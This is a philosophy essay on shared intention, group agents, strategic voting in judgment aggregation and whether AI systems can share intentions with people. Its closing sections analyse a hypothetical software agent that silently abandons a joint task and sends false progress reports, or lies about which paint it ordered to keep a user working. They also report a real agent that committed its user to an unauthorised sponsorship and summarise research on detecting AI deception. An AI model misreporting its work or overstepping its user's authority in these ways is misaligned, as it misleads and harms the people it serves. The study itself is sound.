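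Contract law gives more weight to what people say and do than to what they privately intend. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), Zehmer and his wife signed a note in their restaurant agreeing to sell their farm to Lucy for $50,000. Zehmer later said that he had been drinking and that it was a joke. Virginia's highest court enforced the sale because Lucy had reasonably taken the offer seriously. It held that a person's outward words and acts can bind him whatever he secretly thinks.

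Of the theories here, Gilbert's comes closest to this rule, because it holds that open expressions create obligations neither party can cancel alone. But the court went further than Gilbert, who requires each person to be really ready to commit. Zehmer wasn't ready if he was joking. The decision fits even better with Velleman's remark that promises bind insincere speakers by convention without turning their words into intentions.

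These rules have different purposes, so they can't settle which philosopher is right. Contract law protects people who rely on what others tell them, whereas the law punishes conspiracy partly because two people set on a crime are more dangerous than one. If Ben were a decorator and signed a contract with Ana as a joke, a court could hold him to it without finding that he had intended to paint. If they had planned a burglary while he was secretly working for the police, it would make little sense to say that her reliance on his word had made him a burglar.

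## Group agents whose members misreport their views

Contracts bind companies as well as people, even when some of a company's directors privately oppose the deal. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some organisations are agents in their own right, which, as the decorating firm showed, does not require their members to share an intention. Roelofs, in *Joint Mental States and Quasi-Agential Groups*, explains their test for agency through the truism that someone who wants a result and believes a certain action will bring it about tends to intend that action. A group passes if its states are related in this way and are mostly consistent with one another. A court can believe that a defendant committed a crime, want to punish such crimes harshly and pass a harsh sentence, even if most of the judges do not have all of these attitudes themselves.

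Often, though, a group's view is only a summary of its members' views. "The people in the park believed it was going to rain" may mean only that each person there believed it. To show that a group has a mind of its own, Pettit needs cases in which its judgments differ from those of its members.

### The train from the airport

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version of Pettit's main example. Three colleagues, A, B and C, have flown to Chicago for a conference and must decide whether to take the train into the city. They agree that they should take it if it is safe enough, quick enough and scenic enough, and otherwise not. Their opinions differ:

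| Question | A | B | C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the train safe enough? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is it quick enough? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is it scenic enough? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Should we take it? | No | No | No | No |

Each of the three colleagues thinks the train fails a different condition, so each would refuse to board. But two of the three think the train meets each condition. If the group took the majority view on all four questions, it would accept the three conditions and reject the conclusion that follows from them.

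To avoid this, the colleagues can vote only on the conditions and let the group's conclusion follow, which Pettit calls a premise-driven procedure. They then board the train, which is rational given what the group has accepted. The procedure also makes earlier judgments constrain later ones. The group has already accepted that the train is safe, so it is committed to that answer if a visitor asks next week. Pettit takes this kind of rational unity as a sign of a mind. The group's conclusion can't be a summary of what its members think, since all three reject it.

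### A lies about safety

A thinks the train is safe but too slow. She can see that the others will outvote her on speed, so she votes no on safety as well:

| Question | A, as she votes | B | C | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the train safe enough? | No (she believes yes) | No | Yes | No |
| Is it quick enough? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is it scenic enough? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Should we take it? | No | No | No | No |

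Safety now fails by two votes to one, and the group stays off the train. B could have got the same result by lying about the speed or the view, and C by lying about the safety or the speed. The vote is so close that each colleague can defeat either condition they accept by voting against it.

The group's reasoning is still valid despite A's lie. The group requires three conditions, finds that one fails, and draws the conclusion that follows. The colleagues even reach the decision they all wanted, but for a reason that only B believes. The group now judges the train unsafe although two of its three members think it is safe, and the visitor will get that answer next week. The answer might even be correct, since B may know more about trains than the others, but A's report of her own opinion is false.

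If the group is an agent with beliefs, A has tried to deceive it about the train, because she has intentionally led it to accept something she thinks is false. But none of the three colleagues has changed their mind about whether the train is safe, although B and C may now be wrong about what A thinks. So someone can deceive a group agent about something without deceiving any of its members about it.

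### When a false vote cannot help

Dietrich and List (2007), in *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation*, asked which rules for combining votes on connected propositions give members this kind of opportunity. They distinguish the opportunity to lie from the incentive to do so. A rule is manipulable if a member who disagrees with the group about some proposition can sometimes make the group adopt her view of it by misreporting her views, whether or not she wants to. It is strategy-proof if no member can get a result she prefers by misreporting, however the others vote.

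Their main result uses two conditions:

- Independence: the group's judgment on each proposition depends only on how the members vote on that proposition.
- Monotonicity: if the group accepts a proposition and one more member starts to accept it, while nobody else changes, the group still accepts it.

*Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (2014) states that a rule is strategy-proof if and only if it is independent and monotonic. This assumes that each member most wants the group to adopt her own judgments, and otherwise prefers results closer to them. Under such a rule, A's vote on safety can affect only the group's view of safety, and can move that view only in the direction of her vote, so lying could only push the group away from what she believes. The premise-driven procedure violates independence because the group's judgment about boarding depends on votes about other things.

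Taking the majority view on all four questions meets both conditions, but it left the colleagues with inconsistent judgments. They could let A decide everything, which would be consistent and strategy-proof, but the group would then have no mind apart from A's. Or they could reject any proposition that not all three accept. This works for the train, because all three accept boarding exactly when all three accept every condition. But it gives each member a veto, so the group would board only if everyone wanted to, and the rule could not produce the surprising decision on which Pettit's argument relies.

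When the propositions have more complicated connections, there may be no such solution. Dietrich and List prove an impossibility theorem similar to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. According to that older result, any voting rule under which three or more candidates could win either makes one voter a dictator or sometimes rewards voters for misreporting their preferences.

Independence is also a strange requirement for a group that is supposed to reason. *Approximate Judgement Aggregation* (2010) reports that Bruce Chapman and Philippe Mongin object to it because it ignores voters' reasons for their opinions. The objection applies to the colleagues, because a rule that keeps A's vote on safety from affecting the decision to board also keeps the group from basing that decision on whether the train is safe.

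### Caring about outcomes or reasons

A has the opportunity to lie, but whether she gains from it depends on what she cares about. One simple measure, the Hamming distance, counts the propositions on which the group's judgments differ from hers. If she votes honestly, the group differs from her on speed and boarding, so the distance is 2. If she lies, it differs from her on safety and speed, so the distance is still 2, and she gains nothing if all four questions matter to her equally. Suppose instead that boarding has weight w and each condition has weight 1. The distance is then 1 + w if she votes honestly and 2 if she lies, so she gains from lying only if w > 1.

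Dietrich and List distinguish outcome-oriented members, who care only about the group's conclusion, from reason-oriented members, who care only about its judgments on the premises. If A is reason-oriented, an honest vote leaves the group with one mistake, about speed, and lying would add another, about safety. The premise-driven procedure is strategy-proof for reason-oriented members, but Dietrich and List show that for outcome-oriented members it is more vulnerable to manipulation than voting directly on the conclusion.

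They also find that, with outcome-oriented members, the two procedures produce the same judgments in equilibrium. The train example shows why. Members can never do worse by voting yes on every condition if they want to board, or no on every condition if they want to stay off. If everyone votes this way, each condition gets as many yes votes as there are members who want to board, so the group boards exactly when a majority want to.

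Strategic voting by all the members is a more serious problem for Pettit than A's single lie. His argument depends on the group reaching conclusions that its members don't hold, but when they all vote strategically, the group's conclusion reflects what most of them want. The minutes would still list three conditions and a valid inference, but the reasoning would make no difference to the decision. So Pettit's case for a group mind holds only for groups in which enough members report their views on the premises honestly.

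Discussion before a vote may discourage members from misreporting their views. A may have to defend her claim that the train is unsafe to C, who thinks it is safe, and then to the visitor. She might decide that lying isn't worth the trouble. But a good liar might enjoy the argument and persuade C as well.

### Whether the members' intentions explain everything

Even when a group's members are honest, we might not need to attribute a mind to the group. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we have no reason to credit something with a mind if other people's attitudes fully explain what it does. The colleagues themselves carry out the premise-driven procedure, and if each intends to keep the group's judgments consistent, those intentions seem to explain why the judgments are consistent. On this objection, the group's judgments appear to diverge from its members' attitudes only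 because the example includes the colleagues' opinions about the train and leaves out their intentions about the procedure.

The encyclopedia replies that the objection makes strong, disputable assumptions about how to explain a group's rationality. A's lie helps show where one could challenge them. A wants to stay off the train, and she uses the group's consistency to get her way rather than seeking it for its own sake. The objector can answer that A still intends the others to apply the rule, and that B and C intend to apply it. That seems right, so the lie alone doesn't refute the objection.

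A better reply is that we still need to mention a judgment in explanations even when we know what produces it. Nerve cells produce Ana's thoughts, but we still explain why she bought paint by saying what she believed and wanted. After A's lie, someone who knew only what the three colleagues think of the train would expect them to tell the visitor that it is safe, since two of them think so. To predict their answer correctly, that person would have to know what the group has judged. The objector can add that the members intend to abide by the group's judgments, but this explanation also has to mention those judgments.

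The reply supports group minds only in List and Pettit's functional sense. Schmid thinks that a group with a point of view would also need a kind of plural self-awareness in each of its members, and a voting procedure doesn't provide that. The reply also fails if one member can get the group to do whatever she likes by lying. The group's behaviour would then depend entirely on her attitudes, so the group would not be an agent.

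### Following a plan without caring about it

A cares enough about the decision to lie about it, but many members of large organisations don't care what the organisation does. Shapiro (2011), in *Massively Shared Agency*, argues that most theories of shared agency leave these people out. In his main example, adapted here to Ana and Ben, a landlord offers each of them $1,000 to do what he tells them. He has Ben scrape the old paint off a house and Ana apply the new paint. Halfway through, Ana announces that she is quitting. Ben replies that he doesn't care, because he will be paid anyway. So Ben doesn't intend that they paint the house. Yet if Ana changes her mind and they finish the job, Shapiro thinks they have intentionally painted it together.

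They share the landlord's plan. On Shapiro's account, people act together when they share a plan for the activity, each intentionally follows his or her part, they resolve conflicts peacefully and openly, all of this is common knowledge, and the activity takes place because they have the plan and follow it. They share a plan if they accept it and someone designed it at least partly for them, so that they could carry out the activity by following it. Accepting a plan means committing to do one's own part and to let the others do theirs. In a large group, only most of the members have to accept the plan, because some will always be lazy, rebellious or corrupt, and those members are not, strictly speaking, acting together with the rest.

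This account allows a lot of deception about motives. Ben can pretend to love the house while hating the landlord. But if he secretly skips the scraping, he isn't doing his part, and if he hides Ana's brushes, he isn't letting her do hers. A few people like this among thousands of employees would not stop the others from acting together, but Ana has no one else to act with.

Shapiro also requires that participants in a shared plan be able to find out about their own parts and those of the people they are likely to work with, though they need not know the whole plan. The decorating firm that wants to ruin a competitor may therefore share a plan to paint the house with its painters. But it doesn't share its plan to ruin the competitor with them if it makes sure they can't discover that plan.

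Shapiro describes authority as a way to make subplans mesh. Friends who sail to Nova Scotia may appoint a captain so that they don't have to bargain about the route in a storm. In large institutions, authority can't depend on what officials privately intend, which is often impossible to find out. Legislators sometimes vote for a bill in the hope of defeating it. An institution can adopt rules under which an "Aye" counts regardless of what the legislator meant by it, just as the colleagues count A's vote on safety regardless of what she believes.

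It is less clear whether A accepts the colleagues' plan. She is following it if the plan is only to vote and abide by the result, but not if it is to pool their honest opinions. Shapiro also requires people to resolve conflicts openly, which counts against A because she settled a disagreement about speed by pretending to disagree about safety.

### Sharing an activity without knowing it

Salomone-Sehr (2023) requires much less in *How to be minimalist about shared agency*. On his account, people act together if and only if their activities conform to a common plan and the plan helps explain why they all conform. They need not accept the plan or know about it. His earlier account of cooperation excluded lies that undermine a partner's agency, but this one covers all shared activities, including uncooperative ones.

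In one of Salomone-Sehr's examples, a vain dancer performs at her best only when she thinks she is alone on stage. The choreographer wants her in a group piece, so he lies to her and arranges the stage to keep her from noticing the other dancers. Salomone-Sehr is inclined to say that she dances together with them, although she believes she is dancing a solo. He admits that such cases are at the margins of shared agency.

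The plan must also lead to the result in the way it specifies. Salomone-Sehr imagines a mother who plans for her two children to clean their rooms as part of a fairer division of the chores. Before she can tell them, their father, who has only half listened to her plan, orders their son to clean his room as a punishment. His younger sister copies everything he does, so she cleans hers too. Both children do what their mother planned, and her plan started the chain of events, but they aren't carrying it out. The choreographer's lie is different because it is part of his plan for getting the dancer on stage with the others.

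On this account, people can therefore share an activity despite almost any lie that a planner uses to get them to play their parts, but not a lie that makes them stop. If Ben falsely tells Ana that the landlord no longer wants the front painted, and she leaves it bare, they no longer conform to the landlord's plan. Force can also rule out shared activity, as with the gangster's rival in the trunk, who is not doing anything.

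Someone may object that "together" no longer means much if a deceived dancer and the people deceiving her count as acting together. Salomone-Sehr thinks the broad notion is useful because it lets critics describe oppressive arrangements as shared activities. His example is a couple in which the husband has a career while the wife does most of the housework. She may have thought of the chores as something she does by herself, when both of them are following a plan that perhaps neither of them made. That is a good reason to have the broad notion, but we still need a theory like Bratman's or Gilbert's to determine whether the participants have agreed to anything.

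### What a group agent needs from its members

A group agent needs a procedure for forming judgments as a group and members who will keep that procedure going, though they don't have to share the group's goals or believe its conclusions. Following a common plan isn't enough. Salomone-Sehr's account of acting together also covers passengers who are leaving a crowded subway car and find, by trial and error, a speed at which nobody collides, but they have no procedure for forming judgments as a group.

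Carrying out a group's decision can be a lot to ask of its members. In the honest version of the train case, all three colleagues have to board a train that each of them thinks they should avoid. If they refuse, the group can't carry out its decision. A's lie is less disruptive than a refusal in this respect, because she votes, lets the others apply the rule and acts on the result.

Pettit requires a group agent to form and revise its views in light of its evidence, and much of that evidence comes from what its members report. The number of false reports needed to change the group's judgment depends on the size of the majority. Among the three colleagues, one lie is enough to reverse the judgment about safety. If seven of nine members think the train is safe, three of those seven would have to lie to reverse it.

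Informal groups depend on frankness in another way. Roelofs describes five friends who would all like to go to the bar together. None knows that the others want to, so nobody suggests it and they all stay home. He concludes that people can have a desire jointly only if they are willing to share such information fairly freely. A group with a voting procedure can overcome this shyness by asking everyone. But it still needs enough members to answer truthfully, and they are more likely to do so if they care whether the group is right about the train as well as whether they have to ride it.

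## Whether AI systems can be parties to a shared intention

Software can cast a vote or accept a request as easily as a person can. Around 1990, computer scientists began to define teamwork precisely enough to guide the design of programs and robots. Their definitions assume that each partner has beliefs and goals and reports them sincerely, and both assumptions are open to doubt for today's AI systems.

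### A goal that neither partner may drop in silence

Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, contrast ordinary traffic, where drivers coordinate without being a team, with drivers who decide to travel in convoy. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, ask what would happen if the convoy drivers had only individual intentions. In their example, A leads B until B knows the way home. Each intends to do his part as long as the other does, and both know this. If A realises that he doesn't know where B lives, he has to give up his intention to lead, and nothing in the arrangement stops him from speeding away. Even if this never happens, B may think it has. When A makes an unexpected turn, B may conclude that A is lost and look for another route. If B pulls over with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way.

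Their solution is the joint persistent goal. Let p be the result that Ana and Ben want, a freshly painted house by Sunday, and let q be their reason for wanting it, a buyer's visit on Monday. In the version given by Smith and Cohen, in *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language*, they have a joint persistent goal when three things are true:

1. They mutually believe that p is not yet true.
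2. They mutually believe that both of them want p to become true.
3. Until they mutually believe that p is true, that p will never be true, or that q no longer holds, they mutually believe that each has p as a *weak achievement goal*.

Mutual belief is another name for common belief. Ana has p as a weak achievement goal if she is in one of four states:

- She doesn't believe that p is true yet, and wants it to become true.
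- She believes that p is true, and wants the two of them to believe this mutually.
- She believes that p will never be true, and wants them to believe this mutually.
- She believes that q no longer holds, and wants them to believe this mutually.

The last three states amount to a duty to tell one's partner that the goal is achieved, impossible or pointless. Smith and Cohen include the fourth state, which the 1990 paper left out. If Ana hears that the buyer has withdrawn, she may stop painting, but she must still tell Ben.

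Levesque and colleagues first tried treating the team as a single agent whose beliefs are the partners' mutual beliefs. This fails because one partner may privately discover that the job is impossible, and then has to give up the goal before the two of them mutually believe that it is impossible. The weak goal covers this interval. Levesque and colleagues also prove that partners with a joint persistent goal are each committed to p, and that neither may drop it merely because she suspects that the other has. Joint projects would fail if everyone quit at the first doubt, and they think persisting is rational because a partner who is wasting her time can count on the other to tell her.

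This definition relies on the simplifying assumption that partners can always reach mutual belief eventually. The two generals with the unreliable messenger can't, so if one of them learned that the attack was pointless, under this definition he would have to keep sending messages forever.

Programs can set up a joint persistent goal with two messages, a request and a confirmation. *Towards Flexible Teamwork* describes the same exchange. Smith and Cohen's proof that the exchange works assumes that agents are sincere, meaning that an agent who wants another to believe something also wants the other to *know* it. Since an agent can know only what is true, this rules out wanting to spread a false belief. Levesque and colleagues admit that their account gives no criteria for avoiding deception. They add that if one party is suspicious of the other's goals, there is no joint commitment, even if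 the other thinks there is. Jankovic's spy, who does her part while suspecting her colleagues, would therefore have no joint commitment with them.

### When a software partner silently gives up

Suppose Ana's partner is a software agent instead of Ben, and it can order materials and operate a spraying machine. On Monday she asks it to help her get the house painted by Sunday, and it confirms. On Wednesday it drops the goal in favour of another customer's job.

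| Time | The software agent | What Ana can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9:00 | It confirms the request and has the goal. | She receives the confirmation and starts scraping. |
| Wednesday, 12:00 | It drops the goal. It doesn't believe that the house is finished, that the job is impossible or that the buyer has withdrawn. | Nothing. A partner who was still working might be silent too. |
| Wednesday, 18:00 | If she asks about progress, it either fails to answer or reports that all is well. | A missing answer would warn her, but a false one would reassure her. |
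| Friday, 8:00 | It has ordered no paint. | The delivery doesn't arrive. This is her first evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's messages. |

From noon on Wednesday, the agent is in none of the four states, so the third clause fails. But the clause was already false on Monday, because it requires the weak goals to last until a particular mutual belief releases the partners, and in this run they don't. Levesque and colleagues use the same reasoning against their own first attempt at a definition. So Ana and the agent never had a joint persistent goal, even if the agent was fully committed until Wednesday. When a partner silently changes his mind, Gilbert holds that the shared intention survives, Bratman's account implies that it lapses, and on this definition the joint commitment never existed. The last result is odd, since the agent on Monday may have been no different from a faithful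 partner. The definition could require only that the clause has held so far, but then Ana could infer nothing about Thursday from a joint commitment on Monday.

The agent would have behaved properly if a supplier had told it on Wednesday that no paint would be available until the following week, and it had set about informing Ana. But the definition sets no deadline for informing her. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) points out that the theory specifies no precise policy for communication. In one implementation, agents announce success as soon as they believe they have achieved it, while in another, STEAM, they weigh whether a message is worth sending. An honest agent waiting for a convenient moment would look just like the silent quitter for a few hours.

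Regular confirmations from the agent could help Ana find out sooner if it has stopped. Levesque and colleagues hold that partners who jointly intend an action are committed to doing it while mutually believing, throughout, that they are doing it. The researchers expect such partners to exchange signals such as "Ready" and "Uh-huh". If Ana expects a signal every evening and the agent simply stops, the missing signal will warn her on Wednesday. But if the agent sends false signals, she won't find out until Friday, when the paint is missing.

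The agent might claim that the escape clause, q, allowed it to quit. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020) criticises Cohen and Levesque's theory of individual intention for not analysing the "other reasons" for which someone may abandon a goal. If Ana and the agent had agreed to work together only while no better job was available, the agent could properly have stopped on Wednesday, but it would still have had to tell her.

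### Intending that a partner succeeds

The agent in this example may do its own part without caring whether Ana can do hers. Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, address this with a model called SharedPlans. A group has a collaborative plan when:

1. its members mutually believe in a recipe for the activity, which may still be incomplete;
2. each member intends that the group carry out the activity, and that the other members succeed in their parts;
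3. individuals or subgroups have plans for the various parts.

In their main example, Kate makes an appetiser and Dan makes lasagna. Dan intends *to* make the lasagna, which commits him to working out how and doing it. Kate intends *that* he succeed. She needn't learn how to make lasagna, but she shouldn't use the mixer when he needs it, and she should help if he runs into trouble. Kate would like to make spinach squares, but they need the only pan suitable for the lasagna, so when she notices the conflict she decides on mushroom puffs instead.

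Agents who follow this model must not *knowingly* hold conflicting intentions. Kate breaks no rule if she plans to make the spinach squares without knowing that Dan needs the pan. Grosz and Kraus accept this risk because partners don't have to know each other's complete plans. But suppose Dan knows what she is making and conceals his plan to use the pan. He can't consistently intend to use it and also intend for her to succeed. If he never intended for her to succeed, his plans are consistent, but they have no collaborative plan. The model thus treats the deceiver and the person he deceives differently, even though each one's plan conflicts with the other's.

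Grosz and Kraus also allow for contracting. Kate and Dan can renovate their house together and hire a contractor to do the floors. They need to believe they can get him to do the work, for example by paying him, but he doesn't have to intend that the renovation succeed. Much of what people ask of AI systems could work this way. If Ana only wants paint ordered, she can use software that has no intentions about the renovation, and she would lose a service rather than a partner if it failed.

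According to Grosz and Kraus, agents that meet their specification will be responsive to each other and committed to the joint activity and to mutual support, as Bratman's shared cooperative activity requires. They need no special we-intentions. But the specification is meant to guide designers, who should build in the capacity for collaboration from the start. A language model learns from text and has no component that its designers have labelled "intentions", so we have to infer any intentions it has from other evidence.

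### Inferring intentions from behaviour

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a test for intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would be just as good were it guaranteed to produce that outcome too. Suppose a man burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys a neighbour's car. If he were certain to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. He would still start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so its destruction is only a side effect.

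The formal version compares policies, which are rules for choosing actions. Let π be the agent's policy, π′ an alternative and U the agent's utility. The agent intends a set of outcomes Y if, for some alternative π′,

expected U under π ≤ expected U under π′, with Y fixed as π would have made it,

and no smaller set of outcomes satisfies this. The last requirement excludes side effects while allowing for several reasons. Someone may give to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her taxes, when no one of these would be enough. She intends all three, but she doesn't intend to receive the charity's newsletter. The full definition also applies the test only to circumstances where the agent's choice makes a difference. A video service that shows addictive content to keep people watching doesn't intend the viewing time it gets when a user falls asleep with the app running.

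Because an observer usually doesn't know a system's utilities, Ward and colleagues offer a behavioural test of intention, in which we fix the outcome and see whether the policy changes. They told OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to make a user say "banana" when he asked about breakfast, and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user's question already mentioned a banana, but kept hinting when the question mentioned an apple. By this test, GPT-4 intended him to say "banana" and didn't intend him to say "apple".

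Suppose Ana's software agent scores 10 if the job goes ahead with cheap paint, 6 if it goes ahead with the durable paint she wants, and 4 if she cancels. It orders the cheap paint and tells her that it has ordered the durable kind. She carries on, so it scores 10. If it had told her the truth, she would have cancelled and it would have scored 4. But if she were guaranteed to carry on whatever it told her, telling the truth would also have scored 10, and there would have been no reason for the false report. So on Ward and colleagues' definition, the agent made the false report intending that she carry on.

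To test this, Ana could tell the agent that she will accept any paint and won't cancel. If it then reports the order correctly, it was probably misleading her to keep her working. If it still says "durable", it may have misread the catalogue, or it may be indifferent between true and false reports once neither can affect its score. Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural and formal versions agree, but only for agents that respond optimally to every change and choose a policy over an alternative only when it is strictly better. Real systems may not meet the second assumption, so Ana can't conclude from an unchanged report that the agent wasn't misleading her.

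*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) uses a matching definition of deception from earlier work. An agent deceives another about a proposition if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the proposition, and the agent doesn't believe it. Belief is also defined by behaviour. Ana believes that durable paint is coming if she acts as though she had seen the durable tins and would have acted differently had she seen the cheap ones. If she plans a single coat because she expects durable paint, she has the false belief. If the agent sets aside money for a second coat, it presumably doesn't share her belief. It also intended her decision to carry on, so it has deceived her.

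This definition is somewhat too broad. If Ana had misread the catalogue herself, and the agent had used a true remark about the weather to persuade her to carry on, the agent would meet all three conditions even though it had nothing to do with her mistake. In the original case, though, the agent causes the mistake and benefits from it. Its hidden subplan also conflicts with hers, so the agent fails the mesh condition, as Ben did when he secretly bought blue paint.

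The same false report might not be intended to mislead. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) distinguishes a language model that produces a falsehood because its training made those words likely from one that favours the falsehood because it will mislead someone. Ana can lose a weekend either way, but only the second model deceives her in the sense of intentionally causing a false belief.

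It can also be difficult to guarantee one outcome without changing anything else. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. The added sentence probably made the request look more dangerous, but the test, naively applied, implies that GPT-4 had intended him to learn how. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) makes the more general point that changing the context can easily change what a language model appears to believe, and that models readily treat the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. When Ana says that she will accept any paint, the agent may respond to more than the guarantee.

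Researchers can define deception without referring to intention. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) defines it as misrepresentation that can bring about some behaviour in the recipient, typically to the deceiver's benefit. It takes this approach from research on animals, because it is unsettled whether attributing intentions to language models is useful. This definition is enough to decide whether Ana should check the agent's reports, but not whether she shares an intention with it.

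### Illusory partners and hybrid agents

Yao's *Acting with AI* (2026) is about legal liability for harm caused by AI agents. Yao argues that these systems create a "functional illusion" of shared cooperative activity. They adjust to feedback, break down a user's goal into steps and keep track of long exchanges, which makes them look like partners in Bratman's sense. But Yao holds that they don't form we-intentions, have no normative commitments and can't take part in common knowledge. Users treat them as partners anyway and supervise them less.

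One of Yao's cases comes from a *New York Times* report. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao describes this as a failure of interlocking subplans, because the sponsorship was never part of a plan that Heyneman shared. This kind of failure doesn't require deception, since an agent can bypass a partner's plans just by not asking.

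Yao asserts without argument that current systems lack the necessary attitudes, and the paper's own summary of Bratman makes this claim harder to defend. According to that summary, behaviour counts as intentional action because of its relation to plans that guide further reasoning and rule out alternatives. If a system's plans did all of this, it is hard to see why its intentions would be illusory. Yao could reply that the plans of today's systems do this only in some situations, which makes the difference one of degree, or that partners must also have normative commitments to each other. The second reply adds a requirement that Bratman does not impose and would fit Gilbert's account better.

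*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025), published in *Philosophies*, takes a more generous view. It argues that a human and a machine can together form a collective agent if their goals align, their abilities complement each other and their interaction is stable. A doctor and a diagnostic system might qualify, because the doctor understands the patient's circumstances while the system finds patterns in thousands of scans. The main premise is that collective agency depends on what the combined system can do. On this view, it is a mistake to start by asking whether each component is conscious or has intentions.

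This invites an objection the article calls "cognitive bloat". If contributing to the result is enough, Ana and her satnav may be a collective agent whenever she drives to the paint shop. The article answers by distinguishing contributions that are part of the thinking from those that are only tools for it. That is the right distinction to look for, but the three criteria don't obviously draw it, since a satnav shares Ana's destination, has information about roads she doesn't know and may have guided her reliably for years.

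Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that the machine is a party to a shared intention. According to the article, AI inherently lacks psychological representations and the capacity for subjective value judgments. The machine would then belong to the collective agent roughly as a voting procedure belongs to a committee. Deception also affects the three criteria unevenly. If Ana's software agent secretly works for the paint manufacturer, its goals don't align with hers, but their abilities still complement each other, and their interaction may be especially stable because she suspects nothing.

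### Electronic agents and agents without plans

Christian List's 2021 comparison of AI systems with group agents starts from the idea that some agents, such as firms and courts, are not human beings. According to *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026), List defines an intentional agent as something with states that represent how things are, states that encode how it would like them to be, and the capacity to interact with its environment on the basis of both. Its "hardware" can be biological, social or electronic. List thinks that firms and states really are agents, because social scientists could not otherwise make sense of what they do. An AI system that meets the definition would be an agent for the same reason.

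Velasquez's objection to corporate agency, which Fourie also describes, applies to software agents too. He argues that only individuals with conscious minds have beliefs and intentions intrinsically, and that we speak of a corporation's intentions only "as if" it had them. A corporation can at least carry out the real intentions of its members, whereas a software agent has no members. List can reply that the "as if" description predicts and explains just as well. That is a good reply if agency is a matter of explaining behaviour, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks agency requires consciousness. Barandiaran and Almendros argue instead that an agent must set its own boundaries, have norms that arise from its own conditions of existence, and actively regulate its dealings with its environment. They conclude that current language models are not agents.

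List's argument also leaves open whether an AI system that counts as an agent can share an intention. A chess program that represents the board and is set to win may count as an agent, but it needn't have any attitude towards its opponent's intentions. To share an intention with Ana, a system would need goals that involve her.

Asarnow, in *Shared Agency without Shared Intention*, describes what such goals might look like in creatures that make no plans. The argument concerns small children and animals, but it also bears on an AI system that makes no plans for the future. Asarnow builds up a series of imaginary creatures with beliefs and desires but no intentions in Bratman's sense. The first has no desires about what others do, and resembles a player in a simple game. The second wants others to act with it. The third also has desires about what others want. When two creatures of the third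 kind go for a walk, each believes correctly that they are both walking, and its strongest desires are that:

- they both walk, partly because each wants to;
- each walks if and only if the other does so from its own desire;
- it responds to what the other wants and does;
- neither does anything incompatible with what the other most wants.

They also have true common beliefs about all this. If they act on these desires, they coordinate, help each other and bargain much as Bratman's partners do. They can't plan a party together, but Bratman's walkers who meet by chance in the street don't plan ahead either. Asarnow concludes that if such brief walks count as shared agency, so do the creatures' walks.

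The main difficulty, which Asarnow calls the precariousness objection, is that desires are less dependable than intentions. A creature can rationally want two incompatible things, or want a result without wanting the means to it. So the walk may end at any moment without either creature having made a mistake. This difficulty would be greater with a software agent whose apparent goals change with the wording of a message. Asarnow's argument makes it harder to exclude an AI system for failing to plan ahead, but the system would still need something like desires, including some about what Ana wants. The last desire on the list would also stop it from deceiving her to get around her wishes.

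### Taking the conditions one at a time

An AI system that *intends that we act* must aim for Ana and itself to paint the house, not merely aim to complete its own tasks. To test this, one could tell it that a charity has already painted the house. If it kept spraying, it would be aiming at something else. One could also let it finish its share while Ana was still struggling with the gutter, and see whether it helped her. To test whether it intended the result to come about through her intention, one could offer it an equally good way to finish without her. If it accepted without consulting her, it would be willing to bypass her.

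The lack of an intention is the greater obstacle here. A deceiver can easily have an intention, as Ben did when he invented the fine, and an agent that misleads Ana to get the house painted is already acting for the sake of an outcome. A system with no intentions couldn't deceive her in the strict sense, so evidence that a system deceives people is evidence that it intends something. But it isn't evidence of everything Bratman requires. Ward and colleagues distinguish the intention with which an agent acts from an intention for the future. A system might choose today's message to influence Ana and still have no commitment that will guide what it does on Saturday.

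To satisfy *mesh*, the system would have to change its subplans when it learns that they conflict with Ana's, or raise the matter with her, even when she couldn't discover the conflict herself. Giving it an explicit goal isn't enough. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) treats plans in such teams as a form of joint commitment, but warns that participants may interpret even a machine-readable goal in incompatible ways. Heyneman's agent might have pursued the goal he gave it and still had a different idea of what he would pay. Ana can correct such a misunderstanding once she sees it. A disposition to deceive is a greater obstacle for any system that has plans, because it would keep her from seeing the conflict.

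*Responsiveness* is the condition that current systems come closest to meeting, since they continually adapt to what people tell them. But only adaptation that serves the joint activity would count. An agent that tells Ana whatever will please her is responding to her, but that doesn't help get the house painted. Deceivers often have to be very responsive in action, because they need to know what their victims have noticed. They fail to be responsive in planning, as Ben did when he lied about the red paint. Deception is therefore the greater obstacle to responsiveness in planning, and neither obstacle seems serious for responsiveness in action.

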